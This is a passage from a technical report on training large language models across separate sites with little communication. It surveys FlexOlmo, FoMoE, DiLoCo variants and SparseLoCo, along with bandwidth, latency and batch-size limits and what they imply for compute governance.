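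*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of what separate training loses. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners built the model for organisations that cannot share their data. Each organisation starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters and makes two copies of its feed-forward layers, called experts. It trains one expert on its own data and keeps the other expert and the attention layers fixed, so every new expert learns to work alongside the same public model. Each organisation also trains a list of numbers that the router, which assigns tokens to experts, uses to identify text that suits the new expert. The experts can then be combined into one model without further training, although briefly adjusting the router on public text improves the result.

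Shi and colleagues compared several methods on four sets of text: general public text, mathematics, educational material and code. The scores are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with final training on public text only | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, equal compute, half the data | 46.3 |
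| Joint training, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat the joint model trained with the same amount of compute. Its improvement over the public model was about three-quarters of that achieved by the joint model trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues call this difference slight, but it was large for code, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the joint model 27.0. Using the fixed public model as an anchor when training the experts mattered a great deal, as a version trained without it scored only 38.8.

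FlexOlmo also needed a good public model to start from. Shi and colleagues trained that model on a trillion tokens in an ordinary cluster, using 512 H100s for three days. They then trained each expert separately on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many, so the separate stage was a small addition. A group that wanted to build a frontier model this way would presumably need a starting model not far behind the frontier, which it would have to train somewhere or obtain from someone else.

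*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends the method to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model behaviours such as reasoning before it answers. At this stage, freezing the shared layers made the experts significantly worse. The proposed explanation is that post-training has to change how the model relates tokens to one another, whereas earlier training mostly adds knowledge that the feed-forward layers can hold. If that is right, separately trained experts can learn new facts more easily than new behaviours.

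### Experts at different sites

Other researchers let the parts communicate during training but reduce the data they send. Moving an ordinary model's experts to different data centres does not work well, because tokens would have to cross the slow links at many layers. *HybridEP* (2025) reports heavy delays from this traffic when bandwidth is low, and the traffic grows with the number of experts each token uses.

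*FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids sending tokens between sites. Every site holds a full copy of the attention layers and other common parts, but only some of the experts. If the router picks an expert at another site, the token skips it. The sites train independently for a number of steps, then synchronise the parts they have in common.

The saving depends on how much of the model consists of experts. In the designs that Sani and colleagues consider, the experts' share rises from about 20% of a model with 150 million parameters to over 60% of one with 26 billion. If experts make up 60% of a model and are divided evenly among four sites, each site handles the common 40% plus a quarter of the 60%, or 55% of a full copy, which is a useful saving but far short of a tenfold one.

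Sani and colleagues report similar figures. FoMoE sent up to 45 times less data than plain data parallelism, but only up to 1.42 times less than earlier methods that already synchronised less often. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from synchronising less often. The model's predictions were as good as the baselines' in controlled tests, where every site had the same hardware, a random share of the same data and a steady connection. Sani and colleagues calculated the benefits for models with around 100 billion parameters but did not train one of that size.

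Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, tried a related scheme over real internet connections. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Every chip stored the whole model but trained only the shared layers and its own experts, which cut its memory needs from 55 gigabytes to 35 so that the model fit on the chip. Early in training they also repeatedly blended similar experts, because otherwise each expert would have learned from too little text.

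Communication fell by only a third. Each chip uploads only the parts it trained but still has to download everyone else's, so this scheme can never cut communication by more than half. Zhang and colleagues found their models competitive with centrally trained models that used similar amounts of compute. They drew those comparisons largely from earlier work, so the effect of separate training is harder to isolate than in the FlexOlmo experiment.

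Designing a model to reduce communication can help even inside a cluster. In *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration*, Sun and Waleffe (2026) put the experts into a few layers instead of spreading them through the whole model, so tokens travel between chips less often. At 31.5 billion parameters, their design needed a third fewer chip-hours than a conventional model of the same size and scored slightly better on average. This is perhaps the closest language-model parallel to the simulations that penalize wiring, because there was a strong reason to limit connections in both.

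### What brain wiring says about AI hardware

AI Impacts, an organisation that forecasts AI progress, studied brain wiring to find out how much of an obstacle communication might be for brain-like computers. Its article *Transmitting fibers in the brain* estimates that local connections make up about 80% of the total length of the brain's fibres and long connections 20%. The article warns that what this means for a computer depends largely on the hardware, because one design could have trouble mainly with long connections and another mainly with short ones. In an accompanying post, *Brain wiring*, McCaslin (2018) says that the lengths reveal little on their own.

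Jacob Cannell makes a bolder argument in his essay *Brain Efficiency*. He examines how close the brain is to the physical limits of computing, because that would affect how much further hardware could improve once AI had matched the brain. He points out that brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, which uses most of the energy at high densities. He estimates that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the lowest possible energy use for its layout.

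In a part of his argument that bears directly on training, Cannell considers a chip that simulates a brain-sized network and has to read all its connection strengths, about 10^15 bits, from memory 3 centimetres away. He calculates that each reading would take almost 3 kilojoules, and 100 readings a second would take 300 kilowatts, while the brain runs on about 10 watts. The brain keeps connection strengths at the synapses and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances. He estimates that this is about 10,000 times more efficient, since each neuron has about 10,000 connections.

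The weakest step in Cannell's argument is his lower limit for wires. He assumes that moving a bit takes a minimum amount of energy for every electron-sized segment of wire. In an ordinary chip, the energy depends mainly on the wire's capacitance and the voltage, so the good match between his model and real wires could be a coincidence. The comparison between moving connection strengths and moving outputs doesn't depend on that limit, because it follows from how many of each there are.

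Cannell also acknowledges that optical signals use far less energy over long distances. They are impractical for short connections on a chip because light's wavelength makes the components too bulky. That problem does not affect links between data centres, which already use optical fibre, so his energy argument gives little reason to keep sites close together.

Brain wiring is a poor guide to compute governance because brains and computing clusters differ in several important limits. It could also support opposite conclusions. Most connections in the brain are short because long ones take more space and energy, which might suggest that AI training will stay in dense clusters that governments can find. But the brain works with few long connections, so training might also work across many small sites with few links between them.

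All of a brain's wiring has to fit inside the skull, but cables between data centres don't take up space the chips need, and fibre is cheap enough that a large developer can lay more.

Delay also matters less in training than in an animal's brain. An animal has to react to a predator at once, whereas DeepSeek's cluster took about 20 seconds per training step. Light also travels about 4,000 kilometres through fibre in the 20 milliseconds that a nerve impulse needs to travel 10 centimetres along an axon one micrometre thick. But chips are correspondingly faster than neurons, so the comparison suggests only that gradients can tolerate the delay, not that traffic can when every layer of a model has to wait for it.

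A brain has only one copy of each connection, so it has no counterpart to the gradients that model replicas exchange in data parallelism. Synchronising less often and compressing the messages may reduce that traffic, but wiring economy in the brain is no basis for estimating by how much.

Most importantly, anatomy provides little evidence about learning. Semedo and colleagues recorded how visual areas interact while an animal looks at an image, which is closer to running a trained model than to training one. Neuroscientists have not established how the cortex selects which synapses to change, or how much long-range communication that requires. Brains are therefore good evidence that an integrated system can run with sparse communication between distant parts, but not that developers can spread gradient-based training over many sites.

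## Calculated limits on one site, many sites and ordinary internet links

Engineers know how much data a training step must move and how fast different links carry it, so they can calculate before anyone builds the hardware how far training could spread. By these calculations, even a single cluster has some limit. The results depend heavily on batch size, which researchers have studied openly only in fairly small models.

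### How large one cluster can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, asked how much training compute a developer could fit into three months before data movement left too many chips idle. A direct test would have required millions of chips, so they wrote a simulator. For each size of training run, the simulator searches the possible ways to split a model across chips and picks the fastest.

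The limit arises because larger clusters have to cut the work into smaller pieces. Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ operations, but the chip reads or writes only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. An H100 chip needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to run at full speed, and with smaller ones, reading and writing its own memory slows it down. Moving data over the links between chips causes the same kind of delay when the pieces are too small.

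Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger model also needs ten times as much text and 100 times the training compute. Finishing in the same three months takes 100 times as many chips. But under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions, the arithmetic in one batch grows only about twentyfold, so each chip does about a fifth as much arithmetic per step.

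With H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a training run reached about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the limit was 7 × 10^28 FLOP. Newer chips don't necessarily raise the limit. The older A100 reached 3 × 10^28 FLOP with a dense model, because the H100 sped up arithmetic more than memory and links.

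A developer can go further by letting chips sit idle, up to a point that no number of chips can overcome. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives it in a few lines. Training N parameters on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens takes 20N / B steps. In each step, data passes forwards and backwards through L layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way. If each multiplication and the message that follows it take at least t seconds, a step takes at least 4Lt. A run that has to finish within T seconds can therefore have at most

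N = T × B / (80 × L × t)

parameters. With three months, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 millionths of a second, this gives about 400 trillion parameters and 2 billion steps of around 4 milliseconds each. The training compute comes to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the latency wall. It is a rough figure, since training compute grows with the square of N and an error in any of the inputs counts twice.

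The same formula gives a good reason not to split layers between cities. Replacing the 9 millionths of a second with the 5-millisecond delay between cities 1,000 kilometres apart lowers the wall by a factor of about 300,000, to around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That was the size of the largest known run when Epoch AI made the calculation in 2024. A developer with distant sites would do better to keep each layer's traffic inside one site and exchange only gradients between sites, because gradients can arrive later.

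### The critical batch size

A gradient calculated from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best change to the model. More text makes the estimate more accurate, so the developer can take fewer, larger steps. Past a certain point, called the critical batch size, more text adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off as

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

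where D is the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality, D_min the fewest that could reach it, B the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size. At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. With batches four times larger still, it would need five times the minimum number of tokens, while the steps would fall only to 1.25 times the minimum.

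Replicas normally synchronise once per batch, so the critical batch size determines the minimum number of synchronisations a run needs and, if the run has a deadline, the time between them.

Bergsma and colleagues fitted their formulas to hundreds of training runs and found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training text and doesn't depend on model size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports much the same pattern from a different training set-up. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed slower growth, which gives a batch of only about 27 million tokens for a dense run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The table shows how much their limit on efficient training changes with this assumption and with better hardware.

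| Assumption | Efficient limit for a dense model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s, slow growth in batch size | 2 × 10^28 |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 |
| Fastest links extended to every chip | 4 × 10^29 |
| Batch size grows as the 0.47 power of training tokens | 3 × 10^30 |
| Tenfold lower latencies and fastest links everywhere | 5 × 10^31 |
| Batch size grows as the 0.33 power of training compute | 3 × 10^33 |

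The last row uses a formula that DeepSeek fitted to its own models, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it rather optimistic. The 0.47 power has better support because two groups independently found nearly the same number. If it holds for much larger runs, the limit for H100s is closer to 3 × 10^30 than to the headline figure. Developers might well run out of money before reaching that limit, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

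Newer hardware affects the limit in two opposing ways. Nvidia's GB200 system joins 72 chips with its fastest links, where the standard H100 machine joins eight, which should raise the limit. But each chip does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, while its connection to chips outside the rack has stayed at 400 Gbps, so chips in different racks have less bandwidth relative to the arithmetic they do. The net effect depends on how a developer splits the model across chips.

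These figures are all forecasts. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach 10^28 FLOP in about three years if training compute kept growing at its recent pace.

### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

If layers stay inside a site and only gradients travel between sites, distance matters much less. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes 23 hypothetical data centres that together would be very hard to power in one place. Each is near a gas power plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects them.

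Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks of GB200s, or 3.7 million chips. At 30% of their peak speed, these could perform about 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, 100 times as many as Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, then the largest run. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed pure pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, because it is the hardest case to spread across sites. A real developer would use much of its computing to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and both are easier to spread.

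Epoch AI extrapolates from Bergsma and colleagues' results to estimate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for this much text. At that batch size, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, each taking no more than 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows about 5% of that time, or a quarter of a second, for synchronisation. Even if every chip sat idle during synchronisation, the run would take only five extra days.

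To synchronise, the sites divide the gradient into 23 parts. Running totals for each part travel round the ring in both directions until every site has the complete sum. Each link carries about one full gradient each way, so with 16 bits per parameter and links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps, or 6 million Gbps), the time is

72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 Pbps ≈ 0.19 seconds

plus 0.024 seconds for light to travel 4,800 kilometres. The switches at all 23 sites add less than a thousandth of a second. The total of about 0.22 seconds just meets the target, and a developer could hide part of it by sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still working on the earlier ones.

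The network needs a bandwidth of six petabits per second, 30 times that of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. It costs about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to construct the data centres and $150 billion for the racks. Laying fibre underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre, and the 120 pairs of fibres needed add only $6,700 per kilometre, which makes roughly $290 million for the ring. About 240 switches per site, at some $20,000 each, add another $120 million.

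The cost table in that estimate omits the transceivers that send and receive light over long distances. At 800 Gbps per channel, each link needs 7,500 channels with a transceiver at each end, so the whole ring needs 345,000 transceivers. If they cost $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. Epoch AI also puts amplifiers at no more than $1,000 per kilometre, which seems low for 120 pairs of fibres. With the transceivers, the network could come to 4% of construction costs rather than under 1%, but that would hardly deter a company spending $240 billion.

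The batch size is a bigger uncertainty. One of the larger models in Bergsma and colleagues' study had 3.3 billion parameters and read about 100 billion tokens, while Epoch AI's example uses 20,000 times as many tokens. Training at the critical size also takes, by definition, twice the minimum number of tokens. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* instead estimates the batch size at which a run needs 20% more than the minimum. Its fit gives about 300 million tokens for a run of 2,000 trillion. Each batch would then take 1.3 seconds, and synchronisation would lengthen the run by about 17%. Doubling the bandwidth would reduce that to 9% and cost about $150 million for extra fibre and switches, plus the cost of transceivers.

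Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's slower growth in batch size is less favourable to the example run. With their allowance for mixture-of-experts models, it gives batches of about 130 million tokens and 0.57 seconds per batch. Synchronisation would add 38% to the training time, so a 100-day run would take about 138 days, which would be expensive but possible.

The number of sites matters more for oversight, because smaller sites are easier to hide. In a note, Epoch AI raises the possibility of using 1,000 or more sites but sees little benefit in them "except perhaps for concealing them". Its figures suggest that the ring would work poorly at that scale. A thousand equal sites would each use 10 megawatts and have about 51 racks. The network ports at each site could carry about 1.5 Pbps in total, a quarter of what a single link needs in the example. Splitting that bandwidth between two neighbours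 would lengthen each synchronisation to about 1.6 seconds, a third of the time per batch. The developer would also need far more switches, or a different method.

### Ordinary internet links

A good business internet connection has a bandwidth of 10 Gbps and a latency of about 100 milliseconds. Epoch AI calculates that such a connection could synchronise a 560-million-parameter model in one second. Sending the gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model over it would take about 32 hours for each of the 1.8 million updates.

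Latency accounts for almost none of the difference between the internet connection and the fibre ring. The internet connection has only about four times the latency, but its bandwidth is 600,000 times lower. A company with private fibre can therefore spread plain data parallelism over a region the size of the eastern United States, while two offices in the same city with ordinary internet connections cannot use it to train a large model.

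Data parallelism over slow links also gets harder as models grow. According to a formula in Epoch AI's article on internet training, a model ten times larger needs so many more chips that the time between synchronisations falls to about a fifth of what it was. Its gradient is also ten times as long, so the links need about 50 times the bandwidth.

With pipeline parallelism, by contrast, a wider model can tolerate a slower link. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law, after the principle in physics that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area. In the paper's simplest version, each machine multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and sends on a result with n² numbers. In a language model, doubling the width of a layer quadruples the arithmetic for each token but only doubles the length of the result sent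 to the next machine, so the ratio of computing time to sending time doubles.

Ryabinin and colleagues measured the share of time that Nvidia V100 chips spent computing when connected at 500 Mbps. For the three standard models, each machine held one layer. The fourth column shows a model they had modified, with three layers per machine and compressed messages.

| Round-trip latency | BERT-base (small) | Width 4,096 | GPT-3 size, width 12,288 | Modified, width 4,096 |
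|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18% | 32% | 82% | 90% |
| 10 ms | 12% | 29% | 79% | 87% |
| 100 ms | 3% | 15% | 60% | 72% |
| 200 ms | 2% | 10% | 49% | 59% |

A signal typically takes 100 milliseconds to travel between continents and back. With that delay, chips training the widest standard model were still busy 60% of the time, while those training the smallest were almost entirely idle.

These numbers are encouraging, but V100s are slow by current standards. An H100 does arithmetic about eight times faster, so it would need around 4 Gbps to be used as fully as a V100 is at 500 Mbps. Ryabinin and colleagues saw this effect in their tests on cloud machines. With a compressed model, low-powered T4 chips ran at 92% of the speed they would have reached with a perfect network, and faster A100s at only 66%.

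The law reduces bandwidth needs more slowly than its name suggests, because developers make larger models deeper as well as wider. The trend that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from past models implies that a model with 100 times as many parameters is only about five times as wide, so a given machine would need about a fifth of the bandwidth. The law also offers little help with splitting individual layers between machines. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that this would be practical at 500 Mbps only for layers more than 65,000 units wide, over five times the width of GPT-3.

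A pipeline can't have more stages than the model has layers, perhaps a hundred. To use more machines, a developer has to run many pipelines side by side, and machines that hold the same layers must synchronise them. In one of Ryabinin and colleagues' tests, 16 V100s trained four GPT-3-sized layers. Averaging the gradients took 7.4 minutes, a small addition to the 168 minutes spent processing the batch. A frontier cluster processes a batch in seconds. Pipeline parallelism reduces how much of the gradient each machine has to send, but at frontier scale the machines would still have to synchronise far too often for a slow link.

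### What the calculations leave out

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail. In practice, they expect failures in clusters of a million chips to be difficult but probably manageable. Epoch AI's example has nearly four million chips, and the links between sites can fail too. A synchronisation also can't finish until every site has contributed. The sites would use power plants' spare capacity, so some might have to slow down when local demand peaks. Epoch AI proposes shifting work to other sites while this lasts, which is sensible but needs software that can do it without stalling the run.

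Epoch AI also assumes that engineers have solved coordination inside each site, which leaves out a lot of difficult work. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens spread over 3.7 million chips gives each chip about 300 tokens, compared with about 31,000 in DeepSeek's cluster. Each site would therefore have to divide the model much more finely than DeepSeek did, and the whole run exceeds Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's basic limit for efficient training on H100s.

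Permits and construction could also take longer than the cost estimate suggests. A ring through many states needs permission from many authorities, and each data centre needs its own builders, materials and grid connection. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, partly because a better method might turn out to need more communication than scattered sites could support.

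Nobody has tested anything close to the full design. The nearest precedent Epoch AI mentions is a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The model in the example would have about 200 times as many parameters.

Calculated limits can be far higher than what people train in practice. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) used the same model of data movement to estimate what someone could have trained in 2012 with the GTX 580, a gaming chip. They found that 16 million of these chips, costing about $5 billion, could have supported a three-month training run of about 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. AlexNet, the best-known neural network of that year, was trained on two GTX 580s in under a week.

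Physics and cost therefore allow one wealthy developer to train a frontier model across about two dozen large sites, with a delay of days or weeks. But they rule out training one by plain data parallelism over ordinary internet connections, unless the machines can send far less data than one full gradient per batch.

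## Experiments with training methods that communicate less

Replicas can send less data by synchronising less often or by sending shorter messages. Either way, they no longer apply the exact gradient that plain data parallelism would give them. Researchers can't tell by calculation alone how much worse the resulting model will be, so they have to train models with and without these changes and compare them. Since 2023 they have done this mostly with variants of DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a Google DeepMind method.

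### How DiLoCo works

The basic idea comes from federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model on their own data and only occasionally average their results. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models. Their method repeats the following round:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters.
2. Each replica takes H local steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.
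3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the replicas average these differences.
4. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared parameters, which every replica then copies.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to two equations:

Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σ [θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)]

θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t))

Here t is the round number and k is the number of replicas. θ(t−1) stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round, θᵢ(t) for replica i's parameters after its H local steps, and θ(t) for the new shared parameters. Σ adds up the differences for all replicas, so Δ(t) is their average. OuterOpt is the outer optimiser, which treats Δ(t) as if it were a gradient.

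Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that average from 1.00 would give 0.92, halfway between the replicas' values. Douillard and colleagues found that this simple averaging worked poorly. Their outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter moves further if the replicas have been pushing it the same way over several rounds.

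In the main test, eight replicas of a model with 150 million parameters synchronised every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower numbers mean better predictions of text. Plain data parallelism with the same data and training compute reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. An ordinary run that processed the same amount of text in smaller batches did better than both, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. Increasing the interval between synchronisations from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

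Adding replicas brought diminishing returns. Douillard and colleagues gave each replica a fixed amount of work, so more replicas also meant more compute. Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one replica to 15.02 with eight, but going from eight to 64, which took eight times as much compute, lowered it only to 14.96.

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges but not the amount of data sent in each one. In the example of DeepSeek-V3 trained over home connections, synchronising every 500 steps would reduce the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. At 8 days each, these would still take about 10 years.

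### Sending the model in fragments

With DiLoCo, the links between sites are idle for hundreds of steps and then carry the whole model while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues spread this traffic out in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). They divided the model into fragments of three layers and synchronised the fragments at different times. With 100 local steps and two fragments, for example, replicas would exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result when it arrives. The replicas also round each number to 4 bits before sending it.

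The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas and 100 local steps. Its loss, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.45, the same as with plain data parallelism. The replicas exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction. The team estimated that training over a 1 Gbps link would take 8.75 hours with the new method and 1,097 hours with data parallelism. With unlimited bandwidth, both would take 6.75 hours.

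In tests on a smaller model, loss rose by less than 0.2% when fragments of an update arrived up to ten steps late. In a run like DeepSeek's, with 20-second steps, ten steps would take over three minutes, so the tenth of a second that a signal takes to travel between continents and back would hardly matter.

Bandwidth still matters for large models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulator to estimate the bandwidth a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need under the original DiLoCo. With 300 local steps, chips would be busy half the time at 1.7 Gbps and 90% of the time at 13.3 Gbps. Plain data parallelism would need 324 and 687 Gbps to reach the same levels. With DiLoCo, a small data centre's 10 Gbps line would therefore be nearly enough to keep chips busy 90% of the time, but a 60 Mbps home upload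 has only about 1/28 of the bandwidth needed to keep them busy half the time.

### Training through hardware failures

In both versions of DiLoCo, a replica that breaks down or falls behind delays all the others at the next synchronisation. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, April 2026) removes this dependence. Each replica trains continuously and exchanges fragments with a central program that holds the shared parameters. When a fragment is due, the program waits for a minimum number of replicas, usually one, and gives the others a short grace period if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text since the last exchange. A replica that missed an update carries on with slightly outdated parameters, while one that was absent for a long time copies a recent state from a healthy replica.

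The team tested Decoupled DiLoCo on a model with 5 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training data. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so a chip fails about every 26 seconds. With eight replicas, the simulated cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training. The figure for data parallelism was 58%, even with software that removes broken groups of chips and continues with the rest. The two models had nearly the same average scores on text benchmarks (69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 for data parallelism) and similar ones on image benchmarks (58.6 and 59.4).

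The training was real, but it used thousands of chips rather than a million. The team applied the simulated failures by shrinking the batch whenever chips were supposed to be missing. The test is therefore good evidence that the model can learn through such interruptions, but the 88% figure depends on how realistic the simulated failures are.

Reliability is also useful inside a single data centre. A developer could adopt Decoupled DiLoCo for that reason alone and would then already have the software to spread a run over several sites.

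In runs without failures, the team found Decoupled DiLoCo comparable to data parallelism at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The text results fit that finding, with the 9-billion-parameter models averaging 68.0 and 67.8. On images, Decoupled DiLoCo trailed by 0.8 to 2.1 points across the three sizes. That deficit disappeared in longer runs. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens averaged 52.1 on images, compared with 50.6 for data parallelism, so the earlier gap may have been noise or a disadvantage that more training removes.

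The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas spread across the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all the replicas in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. They call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning such a run would arrange for more bandwidth. They report only the speed of this run, not the quality of the model.

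Replicas can also join for part of a run. In one experiment, the number of replicas repeatedly rose from four to sixteen and fell again, as it might if a company used spare chips at night. This run used the same total compute as one with four replicas throughout, but it took 38% less time and produced a model that was about as good. The sites taking part in a run could therefore change from day to day.

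### Compression with error feedback

Rounding to 4 bits shortens a message only by a factor of four to eight. Sending only the largest changes could shorten it far more, but Douillard and colleagues found that dropping the smaller ones made the model significantly worse. A later method, SparseLoCo, solves this with error feedback, in which each replica stores the changes it didn't send and adds them to its next message.

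Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. After its local steps, each replica calculates

a = β × e + Δ

s = Q(Top-k(a))

e′ = a − s

where Δ is the difference between the parameters the replica started with and those it has now, e the record of unsent changes, and β a number slightly below 1 that makes old records fade (0.95 in this run). Top-k keeps the k largest entries of the total a and sets the others to zero, and Q rounds the entries that remain. The replica sends s and keeps e′ as its new record.

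Suppose a parameter changes by 1 in every round, but only totals above 3 rank among the top k. With β at 0.95, the total grows from 1 to 1.95, 2.85 and 3.71, and the replica sends it in the fourth round. A small but consistent change is therefore sent, but late and slightly reduced. Changes in opposite directions across rounds largely cancel out and take up no bandwidth.

Lidin and colleagues divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each. A value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2^12 = 4,096. Compared with sending every value at 32 bits, the ratio is

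(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146.

Most of each message records the positions of the values being sent. A perfect code would need only about 7.4 bits per position, raising the compression ratio to almost 220, but Lidin and colleagues found that approaching this limit took too much extra processing. The actual ratio is only 73 when measured against 16-bit values, which many developers already use for gradients.

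The replicas also took 30 local steps between exchanges, so in total each one uploaded about 4,400 times less than if it had sent a 32-bit gradient at every step. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, one upload over a home connection would take about 41 minutes, and all the uploads for the run would take about 220 days. That no longer seems implausible, but each participant would still need enough hardware to hold a full replica, and nobody has shown that a model of that size would learn as well with so much compression.

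A further problem with SparseLoCo is that each replica has to download more as the number of replicas grows. Every replica selects different entries and downloads the messages of all the others. With about 146 replicas, those messages together are as large as one uncompressed gradient. In plain data parallelism, machines can add up gradients as they pass them on, so the amount each one receives hardly depends on the number of replicas.

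*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced SparseLoCo and reports that it reaches a lower loss than DiLoCo with 15, 30, 50 and 100 local steps. It also explains that adding compression alone to DiLoCo fails, with or without error feedback. SparseLoCo works because it replaces the outer optimiser's momentum with error feedback, as *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes. That paper applies the same procedure to models divided into pipeline stages.

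The SparseLoCo paper found no harm from rounding values to 2 bits. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper found that rounding to 4 bits raised loss by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. A likely reason for the difference is that SparseLoCo keeps the rounding errors and sends them later. A limit found with one method may therefore not apply to another.

### What additional replicas cost

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with data parallelism. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, tuning the settings separately for each combination. Replicas took 30 local steps between synchronisations. The total amount of training text depended only on the size of the model, so each replica trained on less text when there were more replicas. They then used formulas fitted to these runs to choose settings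 for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

The table gives the loss under data parallelism and the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss was higher or lower.

| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
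| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Charles and colleagues emphasise that DiLoCo improved relative to data parallelism as models grew. With two replicas, it outperformed data parallelism in models with 2.4 billion or more parameters. It also worked well with larger batches, which allow training in fewer steps. Infrequent synchronisation between replicas harmed larger models less than smaller ones.

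A single replica has no others to synchronise with, so its advantage over data parallelism comes entirely from the outer optimiser. The outer optimiser must also account for some of the success with two replicas. Because a developer with a single site could use it too, the performance penalty of splitting a run is better measured against one replica than against data parallelism.

With four replicas, the gap also stopped shrinking. Calculated from the losses, it was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The settings for the two largest models were predicted, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

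Differences of 1% or 2% sound trivial, but loss falls so slowly with scale that they can be expensive. Charles and colleagues summarise their results as

L ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

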